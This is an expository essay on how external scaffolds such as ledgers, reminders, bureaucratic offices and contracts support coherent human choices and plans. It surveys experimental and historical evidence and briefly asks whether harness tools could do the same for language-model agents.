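# How culture and institutions make human behavior coherent, and whether tools can do the same for AI agents

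## What coherence is and how something outside the mind could supply it

Coherence is the degree to which an agent's choices, plans and actions fit together instead of undoing one another. Economists and philosophers have often treated it as a product of the individual mind and a mark of rationality. Some sociologists, psychologists, economists and philosophers instead think much of it comes from scaffolds, which are structures outside the person such as records, rules, roles, tools and procedures. Hooker (1998), in a review symposium on the philosopher Andy Clark's book *Being There*, quotes Clark's view that language and culture draw coherence from "internally fragmented minds". AI agents also rely on notes, task lists and roles, which raises the question of whether scaffolds could make their behavior coherent too.

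A household budget shows the idea on a small scale. Suppose a parent records every purchase in a ledger under food, rent or clothes, and can see what remains for each. The rent is paid on time and the money for a new boiler stays untouched. Then the ledger is lost in a house move. The parent's income and wishes stay the same, but within two months the parent has spent the boiler money on shoes, taken out a loan for the boiler and put off the electricity bill to repay the loan, even though no single purchase was foolish. The Center for Advanced Hindsight's *Measuring Spending With Budgeting* describes how a person relying on memory must keep track of each category's limit and how much of it is already spent, for a month or more.

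The argument that scholars build on cases like this one runs roughly as follows:

1. Without outside support, people's choices, plans and conduct often conflict with one another.
2. With a suitable scaffold in place, the same people's behavior conflicts much less.
3. Nothing else about the people or their circumstances changed enough to explain the improvement.
4. Ordinary adult life is full of such scaffolds.

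Therefore a good part of the coherence that people display comes from scaffolds and not from innate rationality.

John Sutton, another contributor to the symposium on Clark's book, expresses the idea behind the first premise when he calls cognitive order "an achievement, not a given". The third premise is the easiest to get wrong, because people who keep ledgers may already have been tidy before they started. The fourth extends the conclusion from the kitchen-table example to people in general.

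### Three kinds of coherence

A person's choices are consistent when they could all come from one stable ranking of the options. Plans are coherent over time when what someone decided on Monday still guides what they do on Friday. Conduct is coherent across situations when a person who is careful with money at home is also careful with it at work. A person can have one of these kinds of coherence without the others. Someone whose choices fit a stable ranking may still forget appointments, and a person who keeps every appointment may be honest with friends but not with the tax office.

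None of the three is the same as being right. *The roots of rationality* distinguishes the economist's sense of rationality from good reasoning and from behavior that suits an organism to its surroundings. In the economist's sense, choices are rational if they fit a stable preference ordering, whatever process produced them. A miser who ruins every friendship for small savings may be perfectly consistent.

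The standard example of inconsistent choice is a preference that runs in a circle: A over B, B over C, and C over A. Gustafsson (2022) gives a case in *Money-Pump Arguments* where each preference looks sensible. In 1955, a candidate for a university job could have contract A (full professor, $5,000), contract B (associate professor, $5,500) or contract C (assistant professor, $6,000). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C because the higher rank matters more than a small difference in pay, but prefers C to A because that difference in pay is large. Suppose a corrupt dean charges one dollar per swap, and the candidate trades A for C, then C for B, then B for A. This series of trades is called a money pump because it leaves the candidate with the original contract and three dollars less, and the dean can repeat it.

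One objection is that a candidate who knew the dean's whole scheme would take C and stop there. Gustafsson grants this, then changes the offers so that looking ahead leads the candidate to lose money. The dean now makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as the candidate accepts one. The first is to keep A for a dollar, the second is to exchange A for B, and the third is to exchange A for C. The candidate reasons backward. The candidate prefers C to A and would accept the third offer, so refusing the second would mean ending up with C. The candidate prefers B to C and would therefore accept the second offer, so refusing the first would mean ending up with B. Because the candidate prefers A to B by more than a dollar, the candidate pays the dollar to keep A, a contract the candidate could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

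Another way out is to decide beforehand to refuse every offer and then stick to that decision. Gustafsson argues that this fails when spelled out in detail. Still, it suggests that one kind of coherence might make up for the lack of another, since a firm enough plan would protect a person with circular preferences.

Economists look for the same sort of conflict in ordinary purchases. Suppose a shopper spends $10 a week on bread and cheese. In the first week a loaf costs $2 and a cheese $1, and the shopper buys four loaves and two cheeses. In the second week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two loaves and four cheeses. In the first week the shopper could have bought the second basket for only $8, but chose the first. In the second week the shopper could have bought the first basket for $8, but chose the second. No stable ranking on which more is better can produce both purchases.

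*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces tests of this kind from Paul Samuelson's work in 1938 to the procedures Hal Varian set out in 1982. In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases fits one stable ranking if and only if it contains no such conflict, including conflicts that run through a chain of several purchases. He later introduced a measure of how bad a conflict is, the critical cost efficiency index, or consistency index for short. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) defines it as the largest fraction *e* at which the conflict disappears when every budget is multiplied by *e* before the comparisons are made. In the bread and cheese case, *e* = 0.9 gives the shopper a notional budget of $9. The rejected basket costs $8, which is still under budget, so the conflict remains. At *e* = 0.8 the notional budget is $8, so the rejected basket would leave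 no money to spare in either purchase, and the conflict disappears. The index is therefore 0.8. Purchases with no conflict score 1.

An index of 0.8 doesn't always mean that a shopper wastes 20% of their money, though Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, complains that most empirical papers read it that way. That reading is correct in the bread and cheese case, where buying each basket in the other week would cost $16 instead of $20. But Echenique constructs another pair of purchases, also with an index of 0.8, where the same exchange saves 35%. The index reflects only the milder of the two clashes, because removing one link is enough to break a circle. It also doesn't measure how often a person is inconsistent. Echenique imagines Alice, who follows one set of tastes in nine periods out of ten, and Bob, who alternates between two sets, and both score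 0.8.

Murphy and Banerjee (2025) point out in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index* that the index can equal 1 even when choices conflict. This can happen when a rejected basket would have cost exactly the whole budget, because even a tiny cut to the budget makes that basket unaffordable, and the conflict no longer registers. The score also depends on which budgets a person happened to face. Anyone comparing the parent's shopping with and without the ledger would have to use the same prices and budgets both times, and even then treat the score as a rough gauge.

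### Present support, development and selection

A ledger, an office or a market could produce coherence by three different routes.

*Present support* works while the structure is there. The parent looks at the food column, sees $12 left and puts the steak back.

*Development* works by training the person. After ten years of bookkeeping, the parent may know without checking the ledger that money is running short this month. The parent has internalized the ledger and now does unaided what once required a scaffold.

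*Selection* determines who remains in a group without changing anyone in it. A bank that lends only to applicants with tidy accounts will have borrowers with tidy accounts, and a trader whose deals keep undoing one another will go out of business. An observer who sees only the remaining borrowers and traders may conclude that banking and trade make people orderly.

Gerard O'Brien's contribution to the symposium helps to explain why present support and development should work so differently. O'Brien contrasts a notebook with memory as neural-network models depict it. A notebook entry does nothing until someone reads it, and each entry has to be read separately. What a network has learned is spread across the strengths of all its connections, and all of it affects every response. So the parent with a ledger has to open it, while the trained parent can respond without looking anything up.

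The removal test helps tell the routes apart by taking the scaffold away, or adding it, with all else held fixed, and checking whether coherence changes. If the ledger was present support, coherence falls soon after it is removed. If the ledger trained the parent, the parent stays about as coherent without it, perhaps slipping a little over the years. If the bank only selected tidy borrowers, dropping its checks leaves existing borrowers as tidy as before, and the average falls only as untidy ones arrive. Removal alone therefore cannot distinguish development from selection, because individuals stay coherent in both cases. Distinguishing them also requires knowing what people were like before they entered.

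For *Military Training and Personality Trait Development*, Joshua Jackson and colleagues had such information about German men who had to do either military or civilian service after school. The men who chose the military were already less agreeable, less neurotic and less open to experience at school, which is selection. After training they were also less agreeable than the comparison group, and they still were five years later, when they were in college or at work, which looks like development. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Does The Military Make The Man*, all the men became more conscientious over those years, as people of that age normally do. Researchers who studied only recruits could easily have attributed this change to the army. The changes in personality scores were small, and lower agreeableness is not greater coherence, so the study is more useful here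 as a model of method than as evidence for the argument.

*Let it go* (Dupre and Ball, 2026) directly tests what happens to plans kept over time when reminders are removed. In the study, 320 students judged whether strings of letters were words. They also had delayed intentions to carry out, which meant that when they saw a certain word, such as DUNE, they were to press the space bar and type its partner, MANOR. In the first session, some students had the word pairs on the screen as reminders. Before the second session, the researchers told these students that they would have reminders again, either for certain or with a 50% chance, and then withheld them from some. Students who were promised reminders for certain and got them carried out 76% of the intentions correctly, compared with 15% for students who were given the same promise but got no reminders. Students who had never had reminders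 carried out 24% in one group and 29% in another.

The large fall from 76% to 15% is what present support predicts. But it probably overstates what the reminders contributed, since people who never had them did somewhat better than 15%. Students who trusted the reminders reported thinking about the intention less while they waited, and may have stopped keeping it in mind. Dupre and Ball call the evidence that losing the reminders was worse than never having them suggestive, and their statistics on that point are borderline. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, found something similar in a pattern-copying task. When the outside aid became harder to use, people relied on it less, did worse on the task, and remembered more in a surprise test afterward. A removal test therefore needs two comparisons, one with people who still have the scaffold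 and one with people who never had it. Without the second, we would mistake a dependence created by the scaffold for a weakness of the unaided mind.

### The strong claim and the modest one

"Structure makes people coherent" can mean two things. The modest claim is that scaffolds help people be coherent. The strong claim is that most human coherence depends on scaffolds, so people would be far less consistent without them than they now appear.

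The modest claim is well supported for memory for intentions. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* cites experiments in which external reminders cut memory errors by a factor of ten or more. The evidence for the household ledger is weaker. Smits and Günther (2018), in *Do financial diaries affect financial outcomes?*, offered cashbooks to 207 members of microcredit groups in and around Kampala, Uganda, but not to 110 others. About 13 months later, they found no effect on loan repayment, reported income, food consumption or numeracy. Savings differed, but by no more than the small payments that participants received for keeping the books.

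That result is weaker than it looks as a removal test, because a third of those offered the cashbook were not using it at the end, and 40% of the comparison group already kept some kind of record when the trial began. The trial also measured how people fared rather than whether their spending decisions were coherent. Even so, it provides no evidence that giving someone a ledger is enough.

Other trials have had mixed results. Islam, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Diaries and Women's Money Management Behavior*, found that keeping a spending diary improved financial test scores and financial behavior about as much as a standard course did. The trial included 2,364 women in 150 Bangladeshi villages, according to J-PAL's *Financial Diaries and Education to Improve Women's Financial Literacy in Rural Bangladesh*. Frisancho, Herrera and Prina (2023), in *Can a Mobile-App-Based Behavioral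 Intervention Teach Financial Skills to Youth?*, gave Peruvian school leavers a budget-recording app for 27 weeks, together with home visits and text messages. Two months after the program ended, their financial knowledge was slightly better, but their budgeting habits and saving were no different from those of a comparison group. Any help the app gave them with budgeting did not become a habit, and the trial cannot show whether it helped while they had it, because Frisancho and colleagues surveyed habits only before and after.

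The strong claim is much harder to test, because nobody can remove all of a person's scaffolds at once, and results from one task don't show how much of human coherence in general depends on them. In Dupre and Ball's experiment, most of the success depended on the reminders, but the reminders displayed the answer on the screen.

The strong claim also risks becoming true by definition. Naomi Quinn, an anthropologist who took part in the symposium, proposed that shared assumptions inside people's heads, such as Americans' ideas about what makes a marriage last, are scaffolding too. Clark largely agreed, but worried that the notion "could one day grow too broad". If every learned habit of thought counts as a scaffold, coherence is bound to depend on scaffolds, and no removal test could show otherwise. The strong claim has content only if a scaffold is something that could in principle be removed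 while the person remains.

Software makes that easier to arrange. A language model is a program that produces text, and its weights are the numbers that hold what it learned in training. Its context window is the amount of text it can take into account at one time. A language-model agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, using a tool, seeing the result and choosing again. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the tools, memory, task lists, checks and division of labor, and an experimenter can remove any of these without changing the weights. Models, too, can be coherent in one sense but not in another. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' choices are rarely circular (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) but still shift with economically irrelevant features of the question. Other researchers measure error incoherence,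 the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts.

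## Records and accounts, from clay tokens to double-entry books

Suppose a farmer lends a neighbor four sacks of barley at planting time, and the neighbor promises five back at harvest. By autumn they may honestly remember different numbers. A written note preserves the number, so the farmer can still hold the neighbor to the promise. Listing all such loans in sacks of barley also lets the farmer add them up and compare debtors. If one entry shows the neighbor still owing five sacks and another shows the debt paid, anyone who reads the list can see that one is wrong.

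A record can fix the terms of a commitment, make quantities comparable and expose contradictions. This doesn't show that people who keep records behave more coherently, and for most of history the main evidence on that question is the records themselves.

### Tokens and the first writing

People in the Near East may have kept accounts long before they could write. In *Tokens and Writing* (2013), the archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat argues that small clay shapes, which appeared from Jordan to Iran around 7500 BC, were counters for goods. Cones, spheres and disks stood for measures of grain, and a tetrahedron stood for a unit of labor. By about 3300 BC, more elaborate tokens stood for a sheep, a jar of oil or a garment. People used one token for each unit, so three jars of oil took three oil tokens, and no token meant "three" on its own.

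Around 3300 BC people began to keep tokens in clay envelopes and to press marks on the outside to show what was inside. Later they pressed the same marks into solid tablets, without tokens, and the marks developed into cuneiform, according to the Mathematical Association of America. Schmandt-Besserat argues that abstract numbers came only after writing. The marked envelope recorded the same account twice. If the marks showed five measures of grain and the envelope contained four cones, either party could break it open and find the discrepancy.

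Some archaeologists doubt the first part of this story. *Reconsidering "Tokens"* dates the earliest clay tokens to the tenth millennium BC and notes that scholars have largely assumed they served as records from the start. They may instead have been everyday tools with many uses. People also kept using them into the first millennium BC, so writing did not simply replace them. If the doubts are justified, clay cones found in a Neolithic village do not prove that anyone there kept accounts.

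The first written tablets are better evidence. *The role of writing and recordkeeping in the cultural evolution of human cooperation* (Mullins, Whitehouse and Atkinson, 2013) describes how Mesopotamian officials used writing to list workers, rations and livestock before anyone used it for messages or to record events. These lists had no equivalent in speech, which suggests that writing did something talk and memory could not, though it doesn't show that the officials made more consistent decisions than their predecessors.

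Comparisons across societies have the same weakness. Basu, Kirk and Waymire (2009), in *Memory, transaction records, and The Wealth of Nations*, found that societies that record transactions have more trade between strangers and more specialized work. But trade may also lead to record-keeping, since societies that trade a lot have more to write down.

### Goody's claim and the Vai of Liberia

Jack Goody, a British anthropologist, gave the most influential account of how writing affects thought. Suppose an elder says in spring that a field belongs to the older of two brothers, and in autumn that it belongs to the younger. Listeners will notice the conflict only if they remember the first statement. A written list puts the two statements side by side. A table is stricter because it has one cell for each field, so whoever fills it in must choose one brother or leave a visible gap. Mullins and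 colleagues credit Goody with the similar point that readers can find contradictions in written laws and religious texts by comparing them directly.

This claim has two versions. The first is about present support: people catch contradictions because the page is in front of them. The second is about development: learning to read and write makes people better at abstract and logical thinking even without a page. Lloyd (2024), in *The Economic Consequences of the Invention of Writing*, still credits literacy and numeracy with profound effects on abstract thought. Plato's Socrates feared the opposite, that learners would rely on external marks and stop using their memories. Dupre and Ball's students give that fear some support, since they did badly when promised reminders failed to appear.

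The evidence for the second version used to come from studies of schooling. In the 1960s Patricia Greenfield gave Wolof children in Senegal pictures and objects to sort. Children who went to school switched more often from sorting by, for example, color to sorting by function, and found it easier to explain why things belonged together. But children learn more than reading at school, so the comparison could not show which part of schooling made the difference.

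*Literacy without Schooling* (Scribner and Cole, 1978) separated the effects of literacy from those of schooling by studying the Vai, a people of northwestern Liberia. The Vai had invented a script for their language about 150 years earlier and passed it on without schools or professional teachers. Between 20% and 25% of Vai men could read and write it. Scribner and Cole gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 Vai adults, including sorting and reasoning tasks like those others had used to support claims about literacy. People with more years of formal schooling did better, but those who knew only the Vai script did not differ significantly from people who could not read at all.

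A second round of tests measured whether knowing the script at least made people better at analyzing language. Vai readers were slightly better at some tasks, such as explaining what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. But people who did well on one such task were hardly more likely to do well on another, which is evidence against a single underlying ability.

Scribner and Cole then watched how the Vai used their script and designed tests based on those uses. Letters were the most common use, so the researchers taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it, without the board, to someone who had never seen the game. Men who knew the script gave much fuller explanations, both face to face and in a dictated letter. They nearly always began by saying what kind of game it was, just as Vai letters begin by stating their purpose.

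Another test drew on the difficulty of reading the script. It has no spaces between words and no marks for tone, so readers say strings of syllables aloud until they make sense. Experienced readers understood recorded sentences broken into syllables better than everyone else did, but they had no advantage when recorded sentences were broken into words.

These results count strongly against the idea that writing by itself makes people more logical in general. They don't show that it never could, because the Vai used writing for only a few purposes, and Scribner and Cole expected wider effects where people use it for more. The narrow benefits may also be partly due to selection, since people who were already good at explaining things may have been more likely to learn the script.

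The study is also almost no evidence against the first version of Goody's claim, because it tested what literate people could do without a page in front of them. A Vai trader might well find a mistake in a ledger that they would miss in conversation, but Scribner and Cole did not test that.

### Do records help people repay one another?

The Vai also used their script to list funeral gifts, because the family had to return each one in kind or in money. *Recordkeeping Alters Economic History by Promoting Reciprocity* (Basu, Dickhaut and colleagues, 2009) reports a laboratory test of whether records help people keep up such exchanges.

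In their game, one investor dealt anonymously with five trustees over ten periods. Each period, the investor had 10 units of experimental money per trustee and decided how much to send. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the trustee chose how much to give back. If an investor sent 6 units, the trustee received 18. The investor ended up with 13 units if the trustee returned 9, but only 4 if the trustee returned nothing. After several periods, an investor had dozens of such results to remember. Only some investors and trustees could use an electronic notebook.

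Mullins and colleagues report the results of a study by Basu and colleagues, who gave every player an image score, a running measure of how cooperative that player had been, and measured how closely investors' scores followed those of their trustees. The average correlation was more than twice as high with the notebook as without it. The *p*-value was 0.05, so a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in twenty if the notebook had no effect. Players also used the notebook more when they had more to remember. In the game with five trustees, 78% kept records, compared with 50% in a simpler version with one.

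This experiment is close to a proper removal test. It gives borderline evidence that a notebook makes people more coherent over time, in the limited sense that they treated a partner more in line with what that partner had done before. It did not test whether the investors' choices fitted a stable ranking.

A later experiment found that records can do harm when people have only one partner. In *An experimental analysis of the effect of recordkeeping over direct reciprocity*, 64 undergraduates played a repeated trust game, first without notes. Then some of them could take notes and knew that their partners could too. Investors in this group began to send less, while those in the comparison group sent more, and trustees with records gave less back. The proposed explanation is that note-taking between two people feels like monitoring and weakens the goodwill they had relied on. People with a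 single partner also need notes less, so there is less benefit to offset this harm. The loss of trust does not necessarily mean a loss of coherence, since two people can be consistently suspicious of each other.

Records that a whole group can see may also make its members behave alike. Jiang, Lunawat and Shapiro (2015), in *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies*, reanalyzed a 1995 experiment in which people played a similar game once. One group had no information about earlier players, and another saw a summary of what the first group had done. Jiang and colleagues used entropy to measure how varied the decisions were. Entropy is 1 for a fair coin and 0.81 for a coin that lands heads three times in four. With the summary, it fell from 3.141 to 2.876 for the amounts investors sent, and from 3.086 to 2.709 for the shares that came back. When they ran the experiment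 themselves with five successive groups, the pattern was weaker and mixed. Each player made only one decision, so even the original result concerns agreement between people and cannot show that any one person became more consistent.

### What a balanced ledger can catch

Double-entry bookkeeping builds a check for contradictions into the record. The bookkeeper enters every transaction twice, once as a debit to the account that receives something and once as a credit to the account that gives it. The two entries must be equal, so total debits must equal total credits.

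Suppose a merchant puts 100 ducats into a business, buys cloth for 54 ducats in cash, and sells the cloth for 90 to Marco, who will pay later. While recording the purchase, the merchant swaps two digits in the credit to cash.

| Transaction | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant invests 100 | Cash 100 | Capital 100 |
| Merchant buys cloth for 54 | Cloth 54 | Cash 45 (should be 54) |
| Merchant sells cloth to Marco for 90 | Marco 90 | Sales 90 |
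| Total | 244 | 235 |

The totals differ by 9, so the merchant knows there is a mistake. Two neighboring digits may have been swapped, because that always changes a number by a multiple of nine. But the merchant can't tell from the totals which entry is wrong, and has to go back to the receipt.

Many other errors leave the two columns equal. If the merchant writes 45 on both sides, each column adds up to 235, but the cash account shows 55 ducats and the chest holds only 46. The merchant would have to count the coins to discover the error. If the merchant charges the 90 ducats to Matteo by mistake, the books still balance, but Matteo is billed for someone else's purchase. The books would also balance if the merchant forgot the sale, which would leave both columns at 154, or invented one.

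The check catches disagreement between the two halves of an entry, but an entry whose halves agree can still be false. It also doesn't test whether the merchant's decisions make sense together. The job candidate caught in the corrupt dean's money pump could debit each dollar to fees and credit it to cash, and the books would balance perfectly. The candidate might stop trading after seeing the fees add up, but the bookkeeping wouldn't require it.

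### Did double entry make merchants rational?

Werner Sombart, a German economist of the early twentieth century, thought double entry helped create capitalism. A household uses wealth to satisfy people's wants, but a merchant keeping accounts records capital as a sum separate from its owners and aims to increase it. Once goods have money prices, the merchant can compare a cargo of pepper with a cargo of cloth by what each adds to that sum. Sombart summed up this attitude in a Latin maxim meaning that what is not in the books is not in the world. Max Weber also saw bookkeeping as part of the calculating spirit of capitalism.

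If they were right about how this worked, early merchants should have used their books to calculate profit and decide what to do next. Basil Yamey, an economist and historian of accounting, began looking for evidence of this in the 1940s. He examined what bookkeepers and writers of the time said about profit and capital accounts, and whether merchants balanced their books regularly. According to a London School of Economics blog post, he found that merchants could have used early double entry to calculate profit but did not. According to Sangster, Yamey repeatedly concluded that the method became useful only with the spread of joint-stock companies in the nineteenth century, when it could produce reports on a company's performance, financial position and return on capital.

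Yamey's evidence is a serious problem for Sombart's explanation, because merchants can't have been guided by profit figures that they seldom worked out. It is less convincing as proof that double entry had no earlier use. Sangster complains that historians who followed Yamey did not try to explain the practices they found. *The evolution of double entry bookkeeping* suggests that the method first improved record-keeping and was later used to measure income. A merchant could have used the ledger to check what Marco owed without ever calculating a year's profit.

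It is also hard to tell whether double entry made merchants more orderly or whether orderly merchants were the ones who adopted it. Sombart himself treated it partly as a sign of how rational the merchant bankers of northern Italy already were. In *Double entry and the rise of capitalism*, Toms (2016) criticizes a recent reinterpretation, and one of his main points is the order in which double entry, capitalism and a "capitalist mentality" appeared.

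The sociologists Bruce Carruthers and Wendy Espeland proposed in 1991 that accounts were both a technique for handling information and a form of rhetoric, meant to convince an audience that a business was legitimate. *The historical significance of double-entry bookkeeping* (Yamey, 2005) later examined claims about this rhetorical influence. If Carruthers and Espeland are right, neat books are weak evidence of orderly decisions, since a merchant might tidy the accounts for a lender and go on trading by hunch. But the need to persuade could also have made conduct more coherent, because a merchant who expected a lender to read the books had a reason to avoid deals that would be awkward to explain. The historical evidence doesn't settle how often either happened.

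So coherence over time is the only kind that experiments have shown records to cause. Reminders help people carry out intentions, and notebooks seem to help them treat several partners according to each one's past behavior. Neither the trust games nor the Vai study tested whether records make choices fit one stable ranking, or whether people who keep careful ledgers become careful elsewhere. Vai readers gained only narrow skills, which makes such a broad change less likely.

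## Offices, procedures and contracts, from Weber to the theory of group agents

A merchant's ledger is of little use to a successor who doesn't know which books to keep or whose debts to collect. Organizations try to settle such things in advance so that they act much the same way even as their members change. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of how they do this. Later scholars asked how closely real organizations match his account, and whether a group can hold consistent views at all.

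### Weber's office

Suppose Ben replaces Anna, who has issued permits for market stalls in a town for 20 years. In a bureaucracy, the stallholders mostly need to know the rules, but under a traditional ruler they would have reason to worry, because they would need to know who was in favor. Weber (1947), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, describes chiefs who handed out tasks and powers to their household staff as they pleased. Under one principle of Germanic law, a court even lost its jurisdiction while the chief was present.

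Ben takes over a *defined office*, a fixed set of duties with the authority to carry them out, so nobody has to work out afresh what his job is. He can issue permits but can't waive taxes, and a stallholder who thinks he has made a mistake can appeal to the office above his.

He also works from *general rules*. In *Bureaucracy*, Weber contrasts modern administration, which regulates matters in the abstract, with rule by individual privileges and favors. If the fee is $50 for every stall, Ben charges what Anna charged, even if he dislikes the fishmonger and doesn't know why the town chose $50.

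*Written files* preserve the details that general rules leave out. Anna may have agreed in March that the fishmonger could keep the corner pitch until December. If she wrote the agreement down, Ben can honor it without relying on the fishmonger's word. In Weber's model, officials record their decisions even where they normally discuss them aloud.

Finally, *person and post are separate*. Anna can't sell her job, leave it to her daughter or take the files home. The fees belong to the town, and she has to account for them. Without this separation, the town might lose the equipment, the money and the records when she retires.

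Weber concluded that bureaucracy is more precise, stable and reliable than any other form of administration, and that people inside and outside it can therefore predict what it will do. He expected a bureaucracy to keep working even after a revolution or an enemy occupation. These are claims about coherence over time, but Weber based them on general experience and did not test them. He was also describing a deliberately pure type of bureaucracy. According to the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics' *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), Weber's readers made his name a synonym for traditional bureaucracy.

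An office may be predictable largely because of how its officials are selected and trained, rather than because of its rules. Weber's officials pass examinations to get their posts, train for years and can expect a career. Ben may act like Anna because they went to the same college.

The sociologist Lynne Zucker isolated the effect of an office in a 1977 experiment. People in a dark room estimated how far a point of light moved. The light was still, but a still light seems to drift in darkness. People's estimates in this situation tend to follow those of their companions. Each participant later sat with a newcomer, so estimates could pass from one participant to the next. They survived better when Zucker described the group as an organization and gave one member the title of light operator than when she presented the participants as individuals. Because a few words of description produced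 this difference, the experiment is good evidence that an office can preserve a practice, even a mistaken one, when the staff changes.

### Decision premises, roles and survival

Weber's rules don't decide every case, so officials still have to think. Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist, explained how an organization shapes that thinking in *Administrative Behavior*, which had four editions between 1947 and 1997, according to *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019). Simon started from the limits of human rationality. People know only some of the facts, can attend to only a few things at once and can't calculate every consequence, so they "satisfice", or settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best one.

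Simon describes a decision as a conclusion that someone draws from premises, some about facts and others about what to aim for. An organization can make its members' decisions fit together by supplying enough of these premises, without making the decisions for them.

Suppose a bank tells its loan officers to approve a loan if the monthly repayment is less than a third of the applicant's income. If an applicant earns $3,000 a month and would repay $900, a cautious officer and a reckless one will both approve the loan, because $900 is less than a third of $3,000. Neither has to work out how the loan affects the bank as a whole.

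Organizations supply premises by dividing the work, setting standard practices, issuing orders and deciding who receives which information. They also train people, who then need less supervision because they have learned the premises. But the premises may conflict. If the bank tells its sales staff to increase lending and its risk staff to reduce defaults, each department may be consistent while the bank approves an applicant on Monday and rejects the same applicant on Thursday.

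Simon's officials still reason toward goals. *The logic of appropriateness* (Olsen and March, 2004) describes people who instead try to do what their role requires. A judge considers what a judge should do in a case like this one, even if another verdict would be better for the judge's career. Judges may be less scrupulous at home, but in court the next judge is likely to reason in the same way, which makes the court's conduct steadier than the private wishes of its members.

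March and Olsen's *Elaborating the “New Institutionalism”* (2005) describes an institution as a set of rules and practices that stays "relatively invariant in the face of turnover of individuals". In their view, rules don't settle everything, because people may not know them and the rules may conflict or allow different readings. Loyalty to one role can also threaten the coherence of the larger system, as when detectives protect their own squad by keeping evidence from the prosecutor.

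Selection could produce orderly organizations even if no manager tried to create one. Suppose two caterers each deliver 100 meals on average, but one delivers between 95 and 105 and the other between 70 and 130. A couple with 100 wedding guests will avoid the second caterer, who may soon go out of business. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that selection generally favors organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. To do this, an organization has to reproduce much the same structure every day, which also makes it hard to change.

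*The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll, 2004) formalizes part of this argument. Its main theorem is that median inertia rises over time in a closed population of organizations. The theorem depends on its assumptions, so it can't show how strong the effect is among actual firms. If the argument is right, though, organizations as a group can become steadier without any of them improving. A steady organization may also keep doing work that is no longer needed.

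### What a contract fixes and what it leaves open

Contracts extend this kind of predictability to people who don't share an employer. Suppose a baker agrees in January to sell a hotel 200 loaves a day at $2 each until December. In June, a café offers the baker $2.60 a loaf. If the baker stops supplying the hotel, the hotel will have to pay $2.70 a loaf elsewhere, and a court would typically make the baker cover the extra 70 cents. Switching to the café would bring in 60 cents more per loaf and cost 70 cents in damages, so the baker keeps supplying the hotel.

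The contract has made it more expensive for the baker to act on the new preference, without making the baker's preferences any more stable. That added expense is limited, so if the café offered $2.90, the baker could break the contract, pay the damages and still be 20 cents a loaf better off.

No contract covers everything. In August the hotel may want gluten-free bread, which nobody mentioned in January. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that the owner of an asset has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. So whoever owns the oven, the baker or the hotel, can decide whether it is used for the new bread.

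Gaps in a contract can discourage investment before any dispute arises. Suppose a $10,000 oven would make the hotel's loaves much cheaper to bake but would be useless for any other customer. Once the baker has bought it, the hotel can threaten to leave unless the baker lowers the price. A baker who foresees this may not buy the oven, even though both sides could have gained from it.

Employment contracts leave much open on purpose. Weber's officials enter their posts by free contract, but the contract can't list every permit they will have to judge. Simon modeled the employment contract in 1951 as an agreement to accept the employer's instructions within certain limits, which lets the employer decide later what needs doing. Much of the consistency in the employee's work comes from the organization's rules, files and premises.

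People may also keep agreements for reasons that have little to do with the law. Stewart Macaulay, a legal scholar, interviewed business people in Wisconsin for a study published in 1963 and found that they often settled disputes without referring to the contract. They wanted to keep doing business with each other and to protect their reputations. So if two firms keep their promises for years, that is weak evidence that the contract is the reason.

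### When rules become ends, or only decoration

The American sociologist Robert Merton thought that the discipline Weber admired could defeat its own purpose. In a 1940 essay, he cited Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who had flown the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials turned him down because he had left the country, even though he had left on Byrd's American expedition to Antarctica.

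Merton argued that organizations train staff to be devoted to the rules because they need them to be reliable. The staff come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them even in situations that the rule-makers never imagined. This is goal displacement, in which a means becomes an end. Balchen's officials acted consistently, so their case is not evidence that rules fail to make conduct consistent. Their decision conflicted instead with the purpose of the residence rule.

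A more serious problem for Weber's account is that the rules may have little to do with the work. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that many formal structures reflect society's ideas about what a proper organization looks like. Adopting these structures brings an organization legitimacy and resources, and makes it more likely to survive. But the organization may not work well if its staff follow them closely, so it separates its formal structure from what its staff actually do. A school might appoint a safety officer and file a safety plan, while the chemistry teacher runs the laboratory as before.

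This also complicates Hannan and Freeman's argument. If inspectors and funders see mainly the files, selection may favor organizations with good files over those with reliable conduct. Carruthers and Espeland's view of account books as rhetoric raises the same problem for merchants. A removal test could show whether a file supports conduct. If the chemistry teacher would behave the same without the safety plan, the plan was never supporting the teacher's conduct, even if it helped the school survive.

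*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) goes further and describes organizations that lack consistent preferences. In these "organized anarchies", goals are unclear, members don't understand how the organization achieves its results, and the people involved in a decision keep changing. Universities are the main example. Suppose a committee meets to hire a lecturer, but the hire stalls because one member brings up parking and another wants to discuss a new computer system. Then a building committee starts work, and the parking dispute moves there. The first committee can now hire someone without having solved the parking problem.

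Cohen and colleagues built a computer simulation with 10 decision makers, 10 choices and 20 problems. Each problem attaches to the available choice that looks closest to completion, and decision makers use the same rule to decide where to put their effort. A choice is made once the effort spent on it covers the demands of every problem attached to it. This can happen because people have solved the problems, because the problems have moved to other choices, or because none had arrived yet.

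The simulation ran 324 times, with different structures, workloads and orders of arrival. On average, it ended with 9 of the 10 choices made but 12.3 of the 20 problems unsolved, so an organization like this can look decisive without solving most of its problems.

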